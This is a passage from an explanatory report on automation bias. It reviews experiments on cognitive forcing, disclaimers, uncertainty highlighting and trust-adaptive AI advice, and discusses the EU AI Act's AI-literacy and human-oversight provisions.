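Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrate for one with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, but picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they answered before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button if they wanted to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

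The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The row for right advice is calculated from the other averages, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly when advice was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

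Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with no advice. Cognitive forcing also seems to have made them a little less accurate when the advice was right. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this small loss nearly cancelled the gain, and overall accuracy barely changed.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but some take longer to use. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 12 questions adds six minutes, whereas clicking a button takes almost no time. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of five). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences were not significant.

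Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. When the advice was wrong, these people chose both ingredients correctly more often with forcing than without (11% against 2%), while the improvement for others was not significant (6% against 3%). But both groups improved similarly on the easier choice of what to remove. On a hard task, people may need more than motivation to benefit from forcing.

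In the study described by Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its explanation before making their own judgement. But answering first can make people stick to their answer, as the veterinary radiologists did.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

Chatbots often display a disclaimer asking users to check the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with two more elaborate changes to the advice. One highlighted words that the language model had generated with low confidence. The other gave an argument for an answer without stating it, so users had to work it out.

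Three of the experiment's 400 participants failed its attention checks. Each participant answered two hard LSAT logic questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ (discrimination) | c (threshold) |
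|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Without the answer stated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting mostly made people more reluctant to accept advice. They accepted less wrong advice and less right advice, although the drop for right advice was not significant. The disclaimer reduced acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of right advice, and was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between the two acceptance rates (p = .04).

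This result is surprising because the sentence was the same under every answer and gave no clue about which were wrong. The sentence may have prompted people to check the reasoning, which they could do because the question contained everything they needed. The result may also be partly due to chance, since Bo and colleagues made many comparisons and each person answered only two logic questions. None of the changes significantly improved the accuracy of final answers.

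The same participants also estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in a jar. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in this task. Leaving out the final answer made people rely much less on both helpful advice (67% of the time instead of 91%) and unhelpful advice (57% instead of 85%), counting any movement towards the advice as reliance. Without the answer, they had to finish a calculation to use the advice, and many seem to have decided that it was not worth the effort.

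The disclaimer added little time, while the other changes made people spend significantly longer on the advice. For the jar questions, leaving out the answer nearly doubled the time relative to the first attempt. Participants rated the advice as less helpful with any of the changes, and as less accurate with highlighting. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent disclaimer, as doctors already do with alarms that go off too often.

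On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. Asking users whether they feel sure is therefore a poor test of whether a disclaimer has worked.

### Adapting to the user's trust

A disclaimer may help someone who trusts an AI too much but harm someone who already doubts it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026, first released in 2025), Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tested advice that changes with the user's trust.

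Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked on 30 problems in the two-stage procedure, learned the right answer after each one and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

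Across the experiments, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between .80 and .95. These figures are not directly comparable with the .425 in the fact-checking experiment, because Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged the decisions made at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Their result shows a clear trend, but it does not mean that a trust score can predict what one person will do next.

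The researchers then adapted the advice to the person's trust. The AI gave reasons for its answer if trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong if trust was above 8. In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, and half of them received adapted advice. The figures cover cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

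| | Ordinary advice | Adapted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Adapting the advice reduced both kinds of error, which a general warning or encouragement would be unlikely to do. Results also improved in the experiments with doctors, who used a simulated AI. Always showing the same explanations worked less well, and always showing reasons in favour of the AI's answer made doctors less accurate overall.

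In the experiments with the simulated AI, people who saw an explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, so the delay may account for some of the benefit. In a separate test, a ten-second pause alone reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Making people wait while the AI appeared to think did not help when trust was low.

The comparison also has a statistical weakness, because adapted advice can change who remains in the low-trust group. Suppose explanations quickly raise the trust of everyone who doubts the AI for no good reason. Those who still have low trust would then differ from the low-trust people who never saw an explanation, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. The results across all disagreements avoid this problem, and they also mostly favoured adaptation, but by less.

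A product would need to estimate its users' trust, since few people would rate their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from what had happened so far, such as how often the AI had been right. Their best estimate correlated at about .5 with people's actual ratings and was poor at identifying moments of very high or low trust. High trust is also justified when the AI is much better than the user, as the researchers acknowledge, so a system that raised doubts whenever trust was high could lead people to reject good advice.

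### The EU AI Act

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, depend on how people respond to training and warnings. Article 4 requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as many AI medical devices, so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias.

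In the 2024 text, Article 4 applied from February 2025. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from August 2027 to those in products that already had their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing organisations' duty under Article 4 to ensure AI literacy and having governments and the Commission encourage it instead. Under the same proposal, the high-risk rules, including Article 14, could start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for products with their own safety rules. The original wording and dates may no longer apply, so compliance depends on the current consolidated text.

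AI literacy under the Act covers more than appropriate reliance. It also includes understanding AI's risks and opportunities and making informed decisions about where to use it. A course could achieve those aims without helping anyone spot a wrong diagnosis, so the evidence on reliance covers only part of what Article 4 is for.

The evidence that training helps people catch AI errors is weak. In the second trial in Pakistan, doctors who had received 20 hours of training still did much worse when the advice was wrong. None of the three trials compared trained doctors with untrained ones, so they do not show that training is useless. Short courses for students have had mixed results, and the more promising one included practice with a chatbot. An organisation has little reason to assume that a general presentation on AI will enable its staff to catch AI errors.

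Even less direct evidence supports teaching people about automation bias. Participants in the studies of warnings and disclaimers were told that an AI can be wrong, but not that people tend to accept its answers too readily. Like a general warning, this knowledge might only make people more suspicious of all advice. Researchers could test this by teaching a random half of a group about automation bias and then giving everyone a mix of right and wrong recommendations.

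Besides awareness, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. For some uses of AI to identify people from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Providers could also build in procedures like those above, such as asking overseers for their own answer first or flagging a doubtful recommendation. The evidence for these procedures is better than the evidence for awareness, although they can make people reject good advice.

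The assumption that a person can reliably check an AI's work also appears outside European law. A diagnostic safety brief from AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, notes that keeping a person in the loop works only if people review the output effectively and consistently, and that they do not always do so. A hospital can test how well its own staff do this by mixing cases with known answers into a training session and counting how often they accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones.
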